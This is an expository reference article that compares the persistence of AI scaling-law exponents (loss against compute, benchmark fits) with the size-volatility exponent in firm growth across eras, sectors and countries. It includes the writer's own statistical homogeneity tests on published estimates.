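# Whether AI scaling exponents persist across eras and domains: a comparison with firm growth

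## Scaling exponents and what it means for one to persist

A scaling law is an equation that relates a property of a system to the system's size, usually by raising the size to a fixed power, called the scaling exponent. Scaling laws became prominent in artificial intelligence around 2020, after researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it. Forecasters have since extended such curves well beyond the data they were fitted to.

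Economics has an older example of a scaling exponent. In the 1990s, a group of physicists and an economist reported that the year-to-year variability of a company's growth falls as a power of its size. Later work checked whether the exponent stayed the same in other years and industries. The AI curves need a similar check because a long extrapolation goes wrong if the exponent drifts. The two best-known sets of fits, the Kaplan law from OpenAI and the Chinchilla law from DeepMind, already give different values for it.

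### Power laws on logarithmic axes

A power law has the form y = A·x^p, where p is the exponent and A is the coefficient. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^p, whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. Physicists call this property scale invariance, and Stanley, Amaral and colleagues (2002), in *Application of computational statistical physics to scale invariance and universality*, contrast it with exponential decay, which has a characteristic scale such as a half-life. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

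log y = log A + p·log x,

which is a straight line. To fit a power law, an analyst plots the data on two logarithmic axes and draws the best line through them. The slope is the exponent, and the line's height at some reference point gives the coefficient. If the analyst switches from dollars to thousands of dollars, the coefficient changes and the exponent does not, which is one reason why comparisons between different systems concentrate on exponents.

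For firms, the relation is σ ∝ S^(−β), where S is a firm's size, σ is the standard deviation of annual growth rates among firms of about that size, and β is the size-volatility exponent. In *Scaling behavior in economics*, Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues grouped American manufacturers by sales, measured the spread of growth rates at each size and obtained β of about 0.2. A firm 100 times larger than another then has 100^(−0.2) ≈ 0.40 of its volatility. If growth rates among small firms have a standard deviation of 30%, the figure for firms 100 times larger is about 12%. If large firms were made of many equal and independent divisions, β would be 0.5, and a firm 100 times larger would have a tenth of the volatility. An exponent of 0.2 therefore suggests that the parts of a firm tend to rise and fall together.

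### Loss and training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, averaged over a body of text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The same compute could train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal frontier is the lowest loss that the best choice of N and D achieves at each compute budget.

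Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write that frontier in a form which, with the exponent renamed, is

L(C) = E + A·(C/C₀)^(−α_C),

where C₀ is a reference amount of compute. The constant E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attribute it to the entropy of the text itself: most sentences can continue in several ways, and even a perfect model could not know which one the writer chose. The compute exponent α_C governs only the part above E. With α_C = 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies that part by 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79, a cut of about 21%. If E is 1.7 and the loss starts at 2.7, it ends near 2.49, so the total loss has fallen by only 8%.

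Model size and training data each have their own exponent, α_N and α_D. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows how these two determine the best split of a compute budget. With that split, the compute exponent is α_C = α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D). If α_N and α_D are both one third, as Liu and Gore argue, α_C is one sixth. A data exponent from one paper would then be twice the compute exponent from another, even though the two results agree.

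The straight line appears only after the analyst subtracts E, which is estimated in the same fit as the other parameters rather than observed directly. Someone who plots the total loss instead will measure a slope of α_C·(L − E)/L, which shrinks as the loss falls. With α_C = 0.1 and E = 1.5, the apparent exponent drops from 0.05 at a loss of 3 to 0.025 at a loss of 2, although the true exponent has not changed.

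A slope that holds only locally like this is called an effective exponent. Curvature can also have other causes. Liu and Gore report that loss falls with data at an exponent compatible with 0.14 to 0.19 early in training, and at one nearer to a third later. In financial data, Stanley and colleagues found one of their straight lines only between about 200 and 100,000 minutes. Any exponent is therefore measured over a limited range and provides little information about what happens outside it.

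### Why the exponent matters more at large scale

Improved training methods can change the coefficient, the exponent or both. Suppose a baseline has α_C = 0.10 and a loss 1.00 above E at some starting amount of compute. One new method lowers the coefficient by 10%. Another raises only the exponent, to 0.11. The table gives the loss above E for each, and the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the baseline would need to match the new method.

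| Compute (multiple of start) | Baseline | Coefficient 10% lower | Exponent 0.11 | Gain from lower coefficient | Gain from higher exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.9× | 1.0× |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 2.9× | 1.3× |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 2.9× | 2.0× |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 2.9× | 4.0× |

The lower coefficient is equivalent to about 2.9 times more compute at every scale, since (1/0.9)^(1/0.10) ≈ 2.9. The higher exponent gives no advantage at the starting compute and overtakes the lower coefficient only at about 38,000 times that amount. A laboratory that compared the two methods in small runs would therefore pick the lower coefficient, which would be the wrong choice for a large enough final model.

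Both patterns appear in real training runs. Chen and colleagues compared several designs with a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A deeper version kept a constant advantage of about 1.08 times. For a version that gains layers partway through training, the advantage grew from 1.30 times at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 times at 10^20. Their fitted curves extrapolate to an advantage of 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP, five orders of magnitude beyond the runs in that comparison.

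The earlier change from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to transformers had a larger effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible part, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

### Loss, benchmark scores and the calendar

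People use the word "scaling" for three different curves, and only the curve of loss against compute has an exponent in the sense above.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a score on it cannot exceed 100%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, scores therefore tend to follow an S-curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit curves of this kind with a slope parameter. In the simplest case, where the curve runs from 0 to 100%, a slope of 1 means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. That raises a score of 5% to 12%, 50% to 73%, or 90% to 96%. Because the same slope produces smaller gains near the top, progress on a benchmark may slow simply because scores are close to the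 ceiling. The slope also cannot be used on its own to determine α_C, since the relationship between loss and correct answers differs from test to test.

The remaining curve plots scores against release dates, so its slope is a growth rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Other measures, such as the length of task that a model can complete half the time, give a roughly straight line when Epoch AI plots their logarithm against time. This line indicates exponential growth rather than a power law because the time axis is not logarithmic.

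Growth rates combine the effects of developers using more compute each year and improving their data and methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects by writing capability as k·log C + b, where C is compute, k is the slope, and b rises as training recipes improve. On the paper's scale, the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. Estimates of k within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family sharing one recipe, ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

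Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute of notable models. At that rate, compute adds about 0.28 units a year if k = 0.20 and about 0.17 if k = 0.12, and improving recipes account for the rest of the yearly gain. Either slope fits the same trend over time, so the jump from 6 to 14 index points a year could have happened whether or not any exponent changed.

### Universality

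The expectation that an exponent might hold across different systems comes from physics. As water is heated under enough pressure, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks until it vanishes at 374 °C. Close to that critical temperature, the difference is proportional to the distance from it in degrees, raised to a power of about 0.33. A magnet whose atoms can point only up or down loses its magnetisation at a different critical temperature, but with the same exponent. The critical temperature and the coefficient depend on the material, while the exponent depends only on a few general features, such as the number of dimensions and the range of the forces. Physicists call this universality, and renormalization group theory explains why the microscopic details don't affect the exponents.

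Stanley and colleagues extended the idea to firms. They described the size-volatility exponent as common to widely different economies and periods, but conceded that the law had no firm theoretical foundation. Liu and Gore propose a version for neural networks, in which the exponents are fixed for current language models and the details of data and architecture change only the coefficients. Lavie and colleagues are more cautious, writing that scaling exponents are "not necessarily universal properties of the data" and can depend on how researchers prepare the data or how the network learns. They add that even the power-law form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

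### What "persist" can mean

In the strictest statistical sense, an exponent persists if estimates from different periods or systems differ by no more than their errors explain, which a homogeneity test can check. Amaral and colleagues make this comparison informally when they call β the same "within the error bars" for sales (0.20 ± 0.03) and number of employees (0.18 ± 0.03). Both estimates come from the same companies, however, so they are more likely to agree than estimates from separate samples.

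The trouble with statistical equality is that it rewards noise. Errors of 0.03 would let quite different exponents pass. Chen and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001 on their slopes, and with errors that small a gap of 0.005 between two independent estimates would fail clearly, whether or not it mattered to anyone. (Their errors probably flatter the precision, because the regression takes E as known.)

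A more practical standard is whether exponents agree within a tolerance chosen in advance. The tolerance has to depend on how far one extrapolates. Power laws with exponents of 0.10 and 0.11 that start from the same point differ by 2% in predicted loss above E after a tenfold increase in compute, and by 13% after a millionfold increase.

Zhang and colleagues apply a tolerance to a whole curve. They estimate a capability boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute, from one period's models, and then measure the share of the next period's models that fall below it. On four of six benchmarks, that share stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point shortfall would still mean that twice as many new models beat the boundary as intended. Because the check tests the boundary's height and slope together, a change in one could also hide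 a change in the other.

Forecasters may care only whether the old fit predicts new data well enough. Chen and colleagues fitted their law on runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, then trained one model with eight times the compute of the largest run. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. This is a real test of the law because the new run played no part in the fit, but it is a weak test of the exponent. Over a factor of eight in compute, exponents of 0.10 and 0.11 give predictions of the loss above E that differ by only about 2%. If that loss is around 1, the difference is 0.02, which is smaller than the forecast error. A law could therefore predict this run well and still have an exponent that leads to large errors at much greater compute.

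### Eras and domains

For firms, an era is a span of calendar years and a domain is usually an industry. Amaral and colleagues studied the years 1974–1993 and split their sample into two ranges of industry codes to see whether the relation held in both. Other researchers have used countries, or organisations other than firms, as domains.

In AI, "era" and "domain" can each be defined in several ways. An era may be a release period. Zhang and colleagues use this definition, and their first four periods cover mid-2022 to March 2025. An era may also be a generation of architecture, such as LSTMs or transformers, or a style of training, as when Epoch AI separates reasoning models from other models. A domain may be a benchmark or a kind of training data, such as text, code or images.

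The two fields are least comparable in how their size distributions change over time. Amaral and colleagues found that the distribution of firm sizes hardly changed over their 20 years, so exponents from different years cover much the same range of sizes. Later AI models, however, are mostly larger than earlier ones, so if the slope differs between two eras, the cause may be a change over time or a bend in a single curve that both eras share. Zhang and colleagues guard against this ambiguity by testing only where the compute ranges of successive periods overlap.

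AI researchers can repeat old experiments, which economists cannot do with the companies of 1974. Gundlach and colleagues trained new LSTMs and transformers over similar ranges of size, though the largest model in their scaling runs had only about 29 million parameters.

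## Firm growth compared across periods and sectors

### Gibrat's rule

In 1931 the French economist Gibrat proposed a model of company growth in which size makes no difference. Amaral and colleagues write it as

S(t+1) = S(t)·(1 + ε),

where S(t) is a firm's size in year t and ε is a random number with the same distribution for every firm. Gibrat also assumed that a firm's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in the next, and that firms do not affect one another. A small toolmaker and a large car manufacturer would then have the same average growth rate and the same spread around it, so the size-volatility exponent β would be zero. The glossary of *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* treats these as two separate claims, Gibrat's law for means and Gibrat's law for variance. Only the law for variance concerns β.

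In the model, random factors multiply year after year, so firm sizes approach a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic axis. The sizes of real companies roughly fit this distribution. The model also implies that the variance of log size grows in proportion to time, but the distribution for American manufacturers hardly changed in 20 years.

Volatility is a clearer failure. *Firm Growth and Scaling of Growth Rate Variance in Multiplant Firms* (Coad, 2007) recounts that the economists Hymer and Pashigian drew attention to the lower volatility of large firms in 1962. They were puzzled that it wasn't lower still, because a large firm's growth varied more than the combined growth of independent small firms of the same total size would have. They also found no economies of scale to make up for the extra risk, so it was unclear why cautious owners would want a large firm.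 Later studies gave no conclusive answer. Economists testing Gibrat's law began to correct their regressions for the unequal variances, but nobody measured β for another three decades.

### The first estimates

*Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (Stanley, Amaral and colleagues, 1996) examined all publicly traded American manufacturers between 1975 and 1991 and found that the volatility of their growth falls as a power of sales over seven orders of magnitude. Amaral and colleagues published a fuller account a year later, covering 1974 to 1993. Both studies used Compustat, a database of the financial reports that listed companies must file.

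Their procedure began with the growth rate r = ln(S₁/S₀), where S₀ and S₁ are a firm's sales in consecutive years, in constant 1987 dollars. They grouped the observations by initial sales and looked at the distribution of r within each group. Gibrat's model leads one to expect a bell curve. They found something closer to a tent: with a logarithmic vertical axis, two straight lines that meet in a peak at the average growth rate r̄. The formula for the tent is

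p(r) = (1/(√2·σ))·exp(−√2·|r − r̄|/σ),

and fitting it to each group gives a value of σ for that size of firm. The slope of log σ against log S₀ is then −β.

For sales, the line ran from firms selling less than $1,000 a year to firms selling more than $100 billion. Amaral and colleagues also tried three measures of size besides sales and number of employees. β was 0.20 for property, plant and equipment, and 0.18 for both assets and cost of goods sold, again with errors of 0.03. The five measures are strongly correlated, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be.

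They also used a method from physics called data collapse, which rescales curves from different systems to see whether they coincide. They subtracted each size group's average growth rate, divided by the group's σ, multiplied by √2, and adjusted the heights of the curves to match. The tents for small, medium and large firms then lay close to the single curve exp(−|x|). This is good evidence that the distribution of growth rates has the same shape at every size, but it is no evidence for the exponent, because the rescaling used each group's own measured σ. The tents would have collapsed just as well if σ had fallen with size in some way other than a power law.

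Conventional theory models a firm through its production technology, and carmakers and drug companies have little technology in common, so the theory gives no reason to expect one β for all industries. Amaral and colleagues therefore raised the possibility that 0.2 was only an average over industries with different exponents. They split the sample into two ranges of industry codes, 2000–2999 and 3000–3999, and plotted volatility against size for each. They judged by eye that the two sets of points behaved alike, but did not report separate exponents. Each range covers many industries, from food to petroleum refining in the lower and from rubber to electronics in the upper, so the two could look alike even if exponents differed between individual industries.

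Bottazzi and Secchi (2003), in *Sectoral Specificities in the Dynamics of U.S. Manufacturing Firms*, divided the firms more finely, into 15 manufacturing sectors. Some regularities in the pooled data disappeared when they separated the sectors, which suggests that aggregation had produced them. The relation between size and volatility persisted, and the published version, *Common Properties and Sectoral Specificities in the Dynamics of U.S. Manufacturing Companies*, describes "very similar scaling relations" across sectors.

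### From firms to countries

*Universal Features in the Growth Dynamics of Complex Organizations* (Lee, Amaral and colleagues, 1998) applied the same analysis used for firms to the gross domestic product of 152 countries from 1950 to 1992, and obtained β of about 0.15. A power law fitted the country data far better than constant volatility did, by a likelihood factor of about e^130, so Gibrat's law for variance fails for countries as well. Adding a curved term did not improve the fit.

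It is harder to say whether countries and firms have the same exponent. Lee and colleagues compared their growth rates using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They first multiplied each growth rate by size to the power β to remove the effect of size, then drew a random tenth of each dataset to reduce correlations between observations. The test gave a p-value of 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so they could not reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical.

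The test is weak support for a common exponent. Using a tenth of the data makes it less likely to detect a difference, and the rescaling removes most of the size effect that β describes. The estimates of β are 0.15 for countries, with no stated error, and 0.20 ± 0.03 for firms. An economy 100 times larger than another would have half its volatility if β were 0.15 and 40% if β were 0.20.

Lee and colleagues also pointed out that both values fall between 0.5, the value for an organisation with equal, independent parts, and zero, the value for one whose parts all rise and fall together. They took this as a hint of a common mechanism, but almost any organisation with partly correlated parts would have a value in that range.

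The group nonetheless grew more confident. In *Scale invariance and universality of economic fluctuations*, Stanley, Amaral and colleagues (2000) called the growth law "immensely robust" and extended it to university research budgets and North American bird populations, largely because the rescaled distributions fell on a single curve. French manufacturers fitted less well, with Coad estimating exponents of only 0.05 to 0.10.

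### Manufacturing before and after 1992

In *Universal fluctuations in growth dynamics of economic systems* (2017), Frey, Matin and colleagues examined whether the exponent had lasted by comparing 1974–1992 with 1993–2015. Two of the four authors, H. Eugene Stanley and the economist Michael Salinger, had also worked on the 1996 paper. For each sector and period, they pooled the yearly growth rates of all firms, sorted them into 20 bins by initial sales, calculated the standard deviation in each bin and fitted a straight line to the logarithms.

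For manufacturing, β was 0.25 ± 0.02 in the early period and 0.26 ± 0.01 in the later one (0.253 and 0.256 to three decimals). The estimates used 25,527 and 40,908 growth rates respectively, and both lines fitted closely. If the two estimates are independent, their difference of 0.003 has a standard error of about 0.020, so the data are consistent with no change or with a change of up to about 0.04 in either direction. A change of 0.04 would alter the predicted ratio of volatility between two firms 1,000 times apart in size by about 30%.

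This is the strongest evidence that β persisted, because the earlier fit did not use the later observations, the procedure was the same in both periods, and the economy had changed considerably in between.

The coefficient did not persist. The intercept of the manufacturing line rose from 0.084 to 0.421, so volatility at a given level of sales rose by a factor of about 1.4 if the logarithms are natural or 2.2 if they are base ten (the base is not specified). Intercepts also rose in nine of the ten broad sectors. Inflation may explain part of the increase, since Frey and colleagues do not mention converting sales to constant dollars, but with β near 0.25, a doubling of prices would raise the line by a factor of only 1.2. A forecaster who applied the 1992 line to later sales figures would have had the right slope but underestimated volatility at every size.

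### Why the early estimate moved from 0.20 to 0.25

Frey and colleagues describe their early-period figure of 0.25 ± 0.02 as "virtually identical" to the original 0.20 ± 0.03, and the error ranges meet. But a gap of 0.05 is surprising, because the two estimates cover much the same companies in the same years and so share most of their sampling error. The gap is also many times larger than the change of 0.003 between the two eras.

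The most likely cause is a change of method. Frey and colleagues had to reconstruct the manufacturing sector from a newer system of industry codes, which may have altered the sample. They also discarded growth rates above 1,000% and defined growth as the ratio S₁/S₀, whereas the earlier papers used its logarithm.

Changing from logarithms to ratios steepens the line. A firm that triples its sales has a logarithmic growth rate of +1.10, and one that shrinks to a third has −1.10, so the two count equally. As ratios they are 3 and 0.33, and the firm that tripled is much further from 1. Extreme growth is most common among small firms, so using ratios raises their measured volatility the most.

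A calculation made for this reference illustrates the size of the effect. It assumes that logarithmic growth rates follow the tent-shaped distribution exactly and that their standard deviation falls from 0.40 to 0.10 as firms become 1,024 times larger, so β is 0.20. For the same firms, the standard deviation of S₁/S₀ falls from about 0.51 to 0.10 after growth above 1,000% is removed, so β is about 0.23. In this example, the definition of growth alone produces more than half of the gap between 0.20 and 0.25.

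The era comparison avoids this problem because Frey and colleagues reanalysed the old data with the new method. If they had compared a new estimate of 0.26 with the published 0.20, they might have concluded that the exponent had risen by almost a third.

### Ten sectors in two periods

Frey and colleagues repeated the analysis for ten sectors that together cover the economy. The table gives their estimates of β with standard errors, and R² for the later period. R² is the share of the variation in log volatility across bins that the line accounts for. The last two columns are used in the homogeneity test below.

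| Sector | β, 1974–1992 | β, 1993–2015 | R², later | Contribution to Q, early | Contribution to Q, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.189 ± 0.012 | 0.189 ± 0.012 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 14.1 |
| Materials | 0.254 ± 0.022 | 0.232 ± 0.017 | 0.91 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Industrials | 0.220 ± 0.022 | 0.253 ± 0.014 | 0.95 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Consumer discretionary | 0.243 ± 0.020 | 0.266 ± 0.019 | 0.92 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
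| Consumer staples | 0.235 ± 0.033 | 0.215 ± 0.021 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Health care | 0.248 ± 0.025 | 0.245 ± 0.012 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Financials | 0.195 ± 0.021 | 0.176 ± 0.063 | 0.31 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Information technology | 0.224 ± 0.022 | 0.248 ± 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Telecommunications | 0.290 ± 0.050 | 0.257 ± 0.019 | 0.91 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Utilities | 0.242 ± 0.039 | 0.105 ± 0.051 | 0.19 | 0.4 | 6.3 |

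Most of the exponents lie between 0.19 and 0.27. In the later period, R² is at least 0.85 in all ten sectors except finance and utilities.

For utilities after 1992, the line accounts for only 19% of the variation. The slope is about twice its standard error. With 20 bins, this is just short of significance at the 5% level, so the data do not exclude Gibrat's law for variance. Frey and colleagues acknowledge in a table caption that utilities do not follow the power law in this period.

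They treat finance as a success because its exponent, 0.18 ± 0.06, agrees with the manufacturing figure. But with an error that wide, it would agree with anything from about 0.05 to 0.30. A shortage of data doesn't explain this, since the later finance sample has 16,962 growth rates, more than any other sector in the table. In the early period, with a third as many observations, the line accounted for 82% of the variation. The relation between size and volatility in finance seems to have changed, even though the printed exponent hardly moved.

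### Young industries

If the power law is a general property of economies, new industries should develop it. Frey and colleagues tracked the standard error of the fitted line in biotechnology, software, and internet software and services, using overlapping five-year windows and 10 bins. In biotechnology, the standard error was 0.5 in 1980 and stayed below 0.1 from 1984 onwards. It fell similarly in the other two industries.

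The points for biotechnology do not form a line in a window that begins in 1981, with 53 firms. By 2005–2010, a line with a standard error of 0.02 fitted 514 firms over four orders of magnitude in size. Frey and colleagues interpret this as self-organisation, in which a new sector comes to follow the same scaling relation as the old ones.

The change might come from the sample rather than from how the firms behaved. A standard deviation calculated from a handful of firms is very noisy, and ten times as many firms would cut that noise by a factor of about three even if their behaviour stayed the same. A wider range of sizes also makes the estimated slope more precise. A simple control would be to draw 53 established manufacturers at random, repeat the fit, and see whether the line disappears for them too, but Frey and colleagues report no such control. The standard error measures only how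 precisely a line fits, so its fall doesn't show that the new industries converged on a slope of 0.25.

### Testing whether the sectors share one exponent

Frey and colleagues conclude that the sector exponents are the same within error, but they do not test all ten together. Cochran's Q is a standard way to do so. It starts from an average of the estimates that gives more weight to the precise ones:

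β̄ = Σwᵢβᵢ / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²,

where βᵢ is the estimate for sector i and sᵢ is its standard error. Q then adds up the squared distances from that average, each measured in standard errors:

Q = Σ(βᵢ − β̄)²/sᵢ².

If every sector has the same true exponent, a typical term in Q is about 1. For k sectors, Q should be around k − 1 rather than k, because the average exponent is calculated from the same data. The number k − 1 is called the degrees of freedom. The chi-squared distribution gives the probability of getting a larger Q by chance.

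The results below are this report's own calculations from the slopes and standard errors that Frey and colleagues published. They exclude manufacturing, whose firms also appear in the other sectors.

| Period and sectors | Weighted average β | Q | Degrees of freedom | Probability of a Q this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, all ten | 0.218 | 16.1 | 9 | 0.06 |
| Early, without Energy | 0.233 | 6.6 | 8 | 0.58 |
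| Later, all ten | 0.232 | 31.2 | 9 | 0.0003 |
| Later, without Energy | 0.244 | 13.4 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Later, without Energy and Utilities | 0.246 | 5.8 | 7 | 0.56 |

Taken at face value, the later sectors do not share an exponent, mainly because of energy. Its slope of 0.189 is 3.8 standard errors below the average, which contributes 14.1 of the 31.2.

But the Energy figures are suspect. The slope, R² and standard error are the same to the last printed digit in both periods, although the number of observations doubled from 3,413 to 6,792 and the intercept changed from −0.112 to 0.465. With a fixed number of bins, R² follows from the slope and its standard error, so only two of the three matches are independent. Even two are unlikely, and no other sector has any. Someone probably copied part of one row into the wrong table.

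Whether the data support a single exponent for all sectors depends on which row is wrong. If the printed figures belong to the later period, energy firms had a distinctly lower exponent after 1992, which contradicts the claim. If they belong to the early period, the exponents for that period come close to contradicting it but do not, and the later value for energy is unknown. Frey and colleagues' tables don't show which row is wrong, but anyone with access to Compustat could check.

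Unlike Energy's figures, those for utilities look genuine, and removing them because they disagree with the rest would assume the agreement being tested. With Energy excluded, utilities alone account for more than half of the later Q. The fairest reading is that seven sectors agree well, utilities probably differ, and finance passes mainly because its large standard error keeps its contribution to Q down to about 1.

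The same arithmetic can compare periods instead of sectors. For each of the nine sectors other than Energy, one divides the change in β between the two periods by the combined standard error and squares the result. The squares add up to 9.1 on nine degrees of freedom, almost exactly what chance alone would produce. Utilities, whose exponent fell by 0.137, contribute half of the 9.1. The evidence that exponents stayed the same over time is therefore somewhat clearer than the evidence that they are the same across sectors.

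These results assume that the estimates are independent, that their errors are roughly normal, and that the printed standard errors are correct, but none of these assumptions holds exactly. Each standard error comes from the scatter of only 20 points, which tends to inflate Q by roughly a tenth. Recessions hit many sectors in the same years, which may push their estimates in the same direction and make Q too small. The regression also doesn't account for the same firm appearing year after year.

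Sectors that pass the test for agreement can still differ by amounts that matter. Consumer staples and consumer discretionary both pass, with later-period exponents of 0.215 and 0.266. These exponents imply that a firm 1,000 times larger than another has 23% of the smaller firm's volatility in consumer staples and 16% in consumer discretionary.

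## Later firm data and models that complicate the fixed exponent

Compustat covers only listed companies, a small minority of all firms. Many governments keep registers of nearly every employer, including those with one or two staff. Economists have used these registers to test whether β is the same for firms in general, and their estimates vary more than those for listed companies.

### Twenty countries

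In *Growth volatility and size* (2018), Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues analysed data from 20 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and much of Europe. Because register data are confidential, experts in each country ran a common program and shared only averages for groups of firms of similar size and age in the same broad sector. The study defined volatility as the standard deviation of a single firm's employment growth over three years, whereas Amaral and colleagues had measured the spread of growth rates among different firms of similar size.

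In manufacturing, the average β was 0.18, close to the original 0.20. Calvino and colleagues put 17 of the 20 countries between 0.16 and 0.24, and concluded that very different economies probably share a common mechanism. But the estimates vary more than that suggests. Only 12 are within the range, and the 17 probably include countries whose margins of error overlap it. The lowest estimates are 0.03 for Japan and 0.06 for the United Kingdom, and the highest is 0.27 for France. A French manufacturer 100 times larger than another would be 29% as volatile, compared with 86% in Japan.

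The slopes and standard errors that Calvino and colleagues publish for 20 countries are enough to test whether the countries share one exponent, though they do not run that test. Cochran's Q is about 219, whereas a shared exponent would give about 19. Without Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Turkey, which they single out as departing from the average, Q is still 74 on 15 degrees of freedom. The standard errors come from the scatter of between 30 and 102 group averages per country and may be too small, but they would have to be more than three times too small to explain the differences among all 20 countries. These differences have no obvious cause, since β was unrelated to GDP, GDP per head or the strength of employment protection.

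Firm age probably explains little of β. Older firms tend to be steadier and are often larger, but adding age groups to the regression lowered the average β only from 0.18 to 0.17. Sector mattered more. In services the average was 0.12, and Italy and Turkey showed no significant relation. Within France, estimates for narrower industries ranged from 0.20 to 0.36 in manufacturing and from 0.10 to 0.41 in services.

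A straight line may be the wrong shape for the study's relationship between firm size and volatility. When Calvino and colleagues gave more weight to groups containing more firms, the average β rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the British estimate more than doubled to 0.14. Because small firms far outnumber large ones, this suggests that volatility falls faster with size among small firms. The program also put every firm with 500 or more employees into one size class, so a change of slope among the largest companies would be almost impossible to see.

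### Different estimates for the same country

Earlier studies had found weaker relations between firm size and growth volatility in Italy and France. Calvino and colleagues cite a β of practically zero for Italian manufacturers from *Invariances and Diversities in the Patterns of Industrial Evolution* (Bottazzi, Cefis and colleagues, 2007). *Corporate Growth and Industrial Dynamics* (Bottazzi, Coad and colleagues, 2011) found that volatility fell with size among French manufacturers, but apparently not along a straight line. The table compares such estimates with those from the registers.

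| Country | Source | β in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amaral and colleagues, listed firms | 0.20 |
| United States | Calvino and colleagues, register | 0.13 |
| France | Coad | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| France | Calvino and colleagues, register | 0.27 |
| Italy | Bottazzi and colleagues | about 0 |
| Italy | Calvino and colleagues, register | 0.17 |

The studies differ in which firms they include and how they define size and volatility. These choices of data and method can change the estimate of β by more than the difference between most pairs of countries, so the gaps between the studies' estimates don't show that any country's exponent changed.

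### A curve in French manufacturing

In *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, a working paper from the LEM institute in Pisa, Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025) examined the shape of the relation between firm size and growth volatility. They used about 1.7 million yearly observations of French manufacturing firms from 2000 to 2019. They excluded sole proprietors and firms in a special tax scheme for very small businesses, because the scheme's sales limits could distort growth. They corrected sales for inflation, sorted each year's observations, and separately each industry's, into 500 bins by size, and calculated the standard deviation of growth in each bin.

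With that many bins, a bend is visible at sales of €350,000. Volatility fell with size with an exponent of about 0.5 below that level, but only 0.05 to 0.08 above it. A firm with sales of €100 million would then have 70–80% of the volatility of a firm with €1 million, rather than the 40% that β = 0.20 implies. Most firms in the sample are above the bend, since median sales were about €680,000 in 2019.

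Fontanelli and colleagues chose the €350,000 threshold for illustration and warn that the two slopes depend on it. The bend itself is more robust, since it appeared in separate years and industries and when they measured size by value added. Its shape varied somewhat over time and more between industries. They also fitted a single straight line to each of 440 combinations of industry and year. The resulting exponents averaged 0.13 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.33, where a negative value means that larger firms were slightly more volatile. Although the average resembles an ordinary estimate of β, it doesn't describe either the small firms or the large ones.

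The result is hard to reconcile with the French estimate from Calvino and colleagues, who obtained 0.30 when they repeated their analysis on individual French firms with at least ten employees. Nearly all of those firms should have sales above €350,000, so the range of sizes cannot explain the gap, but the measures might. A firm with ten employees loses 10% of its workforce when one person leaves, so measuring growth by number of employees exaggerates the volatility of small firms. The two studies also treat steady growth differently. If one firm grows by 10% every year and another shrinks by 10%, they add to the spread of growth rates within a bin, although neither firm's growth varies over time. Fontanelli and colleagues cite indirect American evidence that the two measures of volatility give similar results, so the conflict remains unresolved.

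The American data also show signs of flattening. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) estimated β at 0.204 ± 0.01 for listed US companies, but among the largest firms, volatility fell more slowly with size than the fitted line. The data came from Compustat, which was also the source for the original exponent.

### Independent units, linked units and hierarchies

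Most explanations of β treat a firm as a collection of units, such as plants, divisions or products. Suppose a firm has N units of equal size, and each unit's yearly growth has a standard deviation of s. The firm's growth is the average of its units' growth. If the units are independent, the variance of that average is s²/N, so

σ = s/√N.

Because size is proportional to N, β is exactly 1/2. If all units instead grow at the same rate, σ = s at every size and β is zero.

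A value such as 0.2 must lie somewhere in between, but a moderate link between units is not enough to produce it. If the growth of every pair of units has correlation c, the formula becomes

σ² = s²·(c + (1 − c)/N).

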